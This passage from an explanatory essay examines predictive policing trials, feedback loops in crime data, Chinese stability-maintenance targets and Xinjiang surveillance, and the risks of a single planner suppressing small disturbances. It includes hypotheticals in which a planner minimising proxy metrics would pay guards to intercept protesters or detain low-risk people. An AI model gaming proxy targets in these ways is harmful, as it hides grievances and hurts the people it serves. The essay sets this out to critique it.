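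People can also debate an objective openly and agree on one. Narayanan and colleagues point to the American formula for allocating kidneys, which patients, doctors and the public helped shape. The discussions uncovered flaws the designers had missed, and they made the formula more legitimate. But the process took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

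## Policing, and what happens when stability is the goal

Police can't count crimes as reliably as a transplant service can count the patients who are alive after five years. Many victims never report crimes, and some offences, such as drug dealing, are recorded mainly when an officer sees them. An AI that plans patrols therefore learns partly from records that earlier patrols created. It can still be useful, because burglaries and car thefts cluster in a few places, where a patrol car may deter thieves.

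### What crime prediction has achieved

The best-known field trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model of earthquakes, in which each shock can set off aftershocks. Burglars similarly tend to return to streets where they have succeeded. The model divides the city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the crime rate in each square at time *t*:

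λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate. Each earlier crime there, at time *t*ᵢ, raises the rate for a while. On average, one crime sets off θ more, and the effect fades at rate ω.

The model and a police analyst each chose 20 squares for every shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers would get that day. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues compared accuracy in one division by checking each set of squares on days when officers were following the other map. Each set covered about 1.3 percent of the area. The model's squares contained 4.7 percent of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent.

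The model predicted crime better than the analysts did, but it is less clear whether using it prevented more crime. The paper estimates that patrols following the model cut burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4 percent at average patrol levels, while patrols following the analysts had no significant effect. These estimates compare days with more and less patrol time, but patrol time was not randomised. Officers visited the squares when they weren't answering calls, so a busy day could bring more crime and less patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing.

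A direct comparison of the randomly assigned days shows a much smaller difference. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the model's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of a few percent. Two of the researchers also co-founded PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police.

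Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, report a stronger result from Pittsburgh. Over 12 months, predicted hot spots that officers patrolled had about a quarter less serious violent crime than those they did not patrol, though only foot patrols made a clear difference. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that the patrols led police to arrest too many people from minorities.

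Chicago tried to predict who would be murdered instead of where crime would happen. In March 2013 its police commanders received a list of 426 people whom a model had rated as likely homicide victims. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first year for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*.

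The list included only 3 of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year. People on it were more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as residents with no criminal record, but over 99 percent of them survived the year. They were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on the list, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that figure is based on just nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that officers had used the list to look for suspects.

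Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two thirds of the progress presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that predictive policing needs a well-run response as well as an accurate prediction. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

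No field trial of crime prediction from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Police in Western Australia tried facial recognition in 2026, but it identifies people and doesn't forecast crimes. According to 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), the police commissioner credited the trial with visible deterrence as well as 79 arrests. A count of arrests can't show deterrence without a similar area for comparison.

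### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to help assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime, and the ban generally doesn't cover predictions about places. The word "solely" might also exempt a list like Chicago's, which officials reviewed before sending it out, though such a list would probably count as "high-risk" and need safeguards such as human oversight.

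The United States has no comparable federal ban. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol started, became the first American city to prohibit predictive policing, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The review finds that police have largely moved away from stand-alone prediction products, but that companies now build similar predictions into larger packages with cameras and facial recognition.

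Some of these newer uses intrude more on private life than mapping burglaries does. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarised an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass names to local police, who stop drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime.

### How police records can mislead a planner

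Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records list 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. A planner has one patrol and sends it each day to the district with more recorded offences. The patrol would see one offence a day in either district. After 100 days, the records list 111 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. The first now looks about eleven times as dangerous, although the two still have the same amount of crime and the planner has learned nothing about the second.

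*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule, under which a district with 60 percent of the records has a 60 percent chance of getting the patrol each day. If two districts have equal crime, the share of patrols each one settles at depends on chance and the starting records. If they start with 11 and 10 records, the first will usually end up with between 30 and 75 percent of the patrols, when the right share is half.

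If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, the rule eventually sends every patrol there, but this can take a very long time. If patrols find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent to the other, and each district starts with ten records, it would typically take hundreds of billions of recorded crimes for one district to get nine patrols in ten. It can happen quickly when the difference is larger and old records drop out of the data. In a simulation based on drug use in two Oakland districts, one district got all the patrols within 1,000 days, although it should have had 56.7 percent.

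Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded in places patrolled more often. Suppose the first district gets 90 of every 100 patrols, the second gets 10, and a patrol in either district finds a crime on one visit in ten. The patrols find nine crimes in the first district and one in the second. The planner discards 90 percent of the first district's new records and 10 percent of the second's, which leaves an average of 0.9 records in each. The records correctly show equal crime, and the prediction software doesn't have to change.

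Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because people can phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Adding these reports to the data weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, at the same rate everywhere. If people in one district distrust the police and stop calling, their district will look safe. A planner could check for this by asking people in surveys whether they have been victims of crime, and by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, much as Greece's border system used some of its tests for learning.

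Human planners can fall into the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction software with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is high, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. The software was more accurate and, on average, less biased. But its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer period. In some versions the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities found.

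### When officials must deliver stability

A government that wants stability usually wants people to be able to live and work without fear of violence, shortages or sudden upheaval. A planner can't measure that directly, so it would have to use proxies such as the number of protests, strikes or complaints. These numbers fall both when people have less to complain about and when they are afraid to complain.

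Suppose officials seize land from 1,000 families without paying for it, and 200 of the families travel to the capital to protest. Paying every family $2,000 would cost $2 million. Paying guards $500 for each of the 200 protesters they catch and take home would cost $100,000. Either choice would reduce complaints in the capital to zero, so a planner that had to do that at the lowest cost would hire the guards.

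Chinese officials have faced incentives much like these. People in China can petition higher authorities over grievances such as land seizures and unpaid wages, and many take their cases to Beijing. Local officials have targets for "stability maintenance", and missing them can block a promotion even if an official has done well otherwise. For years the central petitions office ranked provinces by how many of their residents came to Beijing to complain, a practice it reportedly ended in 2013.

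Local governments responded by sending men to intercept petitioners. The Human Rights Watch report *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) draws on interviews with 38 people whom these men had held in "black jails", unofficial lock-ups in places such as hostels and nursing homes. Local governments reportedly paid the operators 150 to 300 yuan a day for each prisoner. Officials in Henan could use red health codes to stop bank depositors from travelling to protest without sending anyone to intercept them.

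The legal scholar Carl Minzner argues in *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009) that these targets can also produce larger protests. Officials fear punishment for a big disturbance, so petitioners learn that a crowd will get an answer when a letter won't. According to a popular Chinese saying, a big disturbance gets a big solution and no disturbance gets none. A target meant to reduce unrest can therefore hide small complaints and reward people who organise large protests.

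### The policing platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghur minority lives, the authorities went much further and tried to identify threats before anyone acted. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined an app that police there used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door.

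According to government documents leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. Human Rights Watch could study only the app, not the central system, so it's unclear how the platform weighed different kinds of evidence.

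The Chinese government was responding to a real danger. In 2014 attackers killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. The government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since 2017, so by its own measure the policy succeeded. But researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more, and the number of attacks doesn't measure that harm. A planner that minimised attacks and gave no weight to wrongful detention would gain by locking up anyone whose risk was even slightly above zero.

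### Does AI surveillance reduce protest?

Martin Beraja and three other economists tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They gathered news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and records of almost three million government purchases. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

To test whether the technology worked, the economists used the weather, since people are less likely to protest on wet days, for example. Weather is a good test because officials can't control it. Good weather for protesting led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere, which suggests that surveillance reduces protest. But the data came from news reports, so if officials who buy more cameras also censor more news, some of the effect could be due to protests going unreported.

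Beraja and colleagues also found that companies that won government contracts produced about 49 percent more new software products in the next two years, for commercial customers as well as for the state. Governments can therefore help improve surveillance by paying for it, which makes lock-in more likely. The study doesn't show that people were any happier with their government.

### Small fires and large ones

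Even a planner that cares only about preventing disasters may do badly if it prevents every small disturbance. In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argue that when managers reduce the natural variation in a system, it loses resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working.

Forest fires are the standard example. From 1935 the US Forest Service tried to put out every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Suppose a forest gains one unit of dead wood a year, and the big trees survive any fire that burns fewer than 30 units. A small fire every ten years burns ten units, and the trees live. If crews put out every fire for 50 years, their record looks excellent until a fire they can't stop burns 50 units and kills the big trees.

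Holling and Meffe write that during those good years the agency tends to concentrate on working more efficiently and pay less attention to the forest, while people build houses nearby because it seems safe. By the time the danger is obvious, letting a fire burn has become politically very difficult. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (2024), by Mark Kreider and colleagues, adds that crews put out mild fires most easily, so the fires that escape are mostly those burning in extreme conditions. The argument applies best to dry pine forests that used to burn often. Some other forests have always had rare, very large fires, and suppression has changed those much less.

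In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (2015), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues studied mathematical models of a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland. In all three, a manager who smoothed out changes over two to four years could make a lasting collapse more likely. Smoothing also hid the wider swings and slower recovery that often warn of a collapse. Because these results come from models, they show that the danger is possible but don't measure how common it is.

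Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth apply the idea to politics in *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), arguing that governments that suppress small political shocks make large ones more likely. They cite Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak ruled for almost 30 years under emergency laws that restricted protest, then lost power after 18 days of demonstrations. This evidence is fairly weak because they chose Egypt after the uprising. North Korea has suppressed nearly all dissent for much longer, and its government is still in power. The comparison with dead wood is also imperfect, because grievances can fade or be resolved, while dead wood mostly builds up until it burns or rots.

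A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gives a better reason to distrust a quiet society. Imagine 100 people in a square. The first will riot alone, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, so everybody ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a planner that only counted rioters would think the second was calm. Suppression makes the danger harder to see, because people who fear punishment also hide how angry they are.

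### When one error affects everything

A single planner could also cause a shock itself. Suppose 50 districts each plan their own food supply, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of making a serious mistake. On average one district goes short each year, and the others can help. If the districts make their mistakes independently and the country's reserves can feed five districts, the reserves will fall short only about once in 2,000 years. If one planner with the same 2 percent chance of error runs all 50, the average number of failures stays the same, but every district fails together about once in 50 years. The planner would have to be roughly 40 times as reliable as a district for the reserves to fall short as rarely.

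This comparison somewhat favours the districts, because they might face the same drought or buy the same faulty software. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day, although those organisations were not under one plan.

But a planner that ran several services would create more of these links. If its population register missed 200,000 migrants, it would send too little grain, water and vaccine to the same places. Hunger and dirty water weaken children, so more of them would die of measles that the missing vaccine should have prevented. Agencies with separate registers would waste some effort counting people twice, but one agency's clinics might notice children whom another had missed.

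### Why people want order anyway

Disorder hurts poor people most. Between 2008 and 2012, Americans in poor households suffered violent crime at more than twice the rate of those in high-income households, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Rich people can move away or hire guards, while a market trader whose stall burns in a riot may lose everything. Conflict is also the main cause of acute hunger, so nobody should treat a civil war as a small disturbance that usefully prevents a larger one.

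El Salvador shows how much people may value safety. Its official murder rate fell from about 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.9 in 2024. Most of that fall came before March 2022, when President Nayib Bukele's government suspended some legal rights and began mass arrests of suspected gang members, but the rate kept falling afterwards. Police have since arrested more than 80,000 people, over 1 percent of the population, many of them with little evidence, and those wrongly arrested had very little chance to object. Voters re-elected Bukele in 2024 by a huge margin. People whom gangs had robbed and threatened for years had good reason to welcome the change.

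A supporter of a single planner could reply that these are arguments against a badly chosen goal, and that the planner could be instructed to preserve resilience and tolerate protest. That is reasonable, but the planner would need to measure several things that a count of protests leaves out.

The most useful warning sign is probably how quickly services recover from small shocks. Suppose a broken bridge cuts a district's deliveries, and the shortfall halves each week. After three weeks, about 12 percent of it is left. If the shortfall shrinks by only 10 percent a week, 73 percent is left after three weeks, and a second accident could arrive before the district has recovered from the first. A planner that saw recovery times getting longer would have a warning even if average deliveries looked normal. It would lose that warning if it rushed in emergency supplies every time and recorded only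 the final result.

It would also have to measure spare capacity, such as how many days of food are in store and how many pumps people can work by hand. Counting suppliers isn't enough, because ten suppliers that depend on the same port can all fail together. Under an ordinary efficiency target, much of this capacity would count as waste, so somebody would have to decide how much extra hunger or illness to accept in a normal year in return for fewer deaths in a bad one.

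A planner needs a measure of grievances that officials can't improve by frightening people. An independent body could run an anonymous survey of randomly chosen households, asking whether their well works and whether they have complained. If 1,000 wells are broken and complaints fall from 400 to 50, either people have found another way to get help or they have stopped asking, and the interviewers can find out which. In a place like Xinjiang, few people would believe that the survey was anonymous, so even this measure depends on freedoms that a planner can't create with a survey.

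The planner would then have to let some small failures happen, including strikes, local experiments that go wrong and elections that remove competent officials. Foresters do something similar when they burn undergrowth to prevent larger fires. In 2022, fires that the US Forest Service had set for this purpose escaped in New Mexico and burned more than 340,000 acres. Most deliberate burns go as planned, but the people who lost their homes had not agreed to take that risk.
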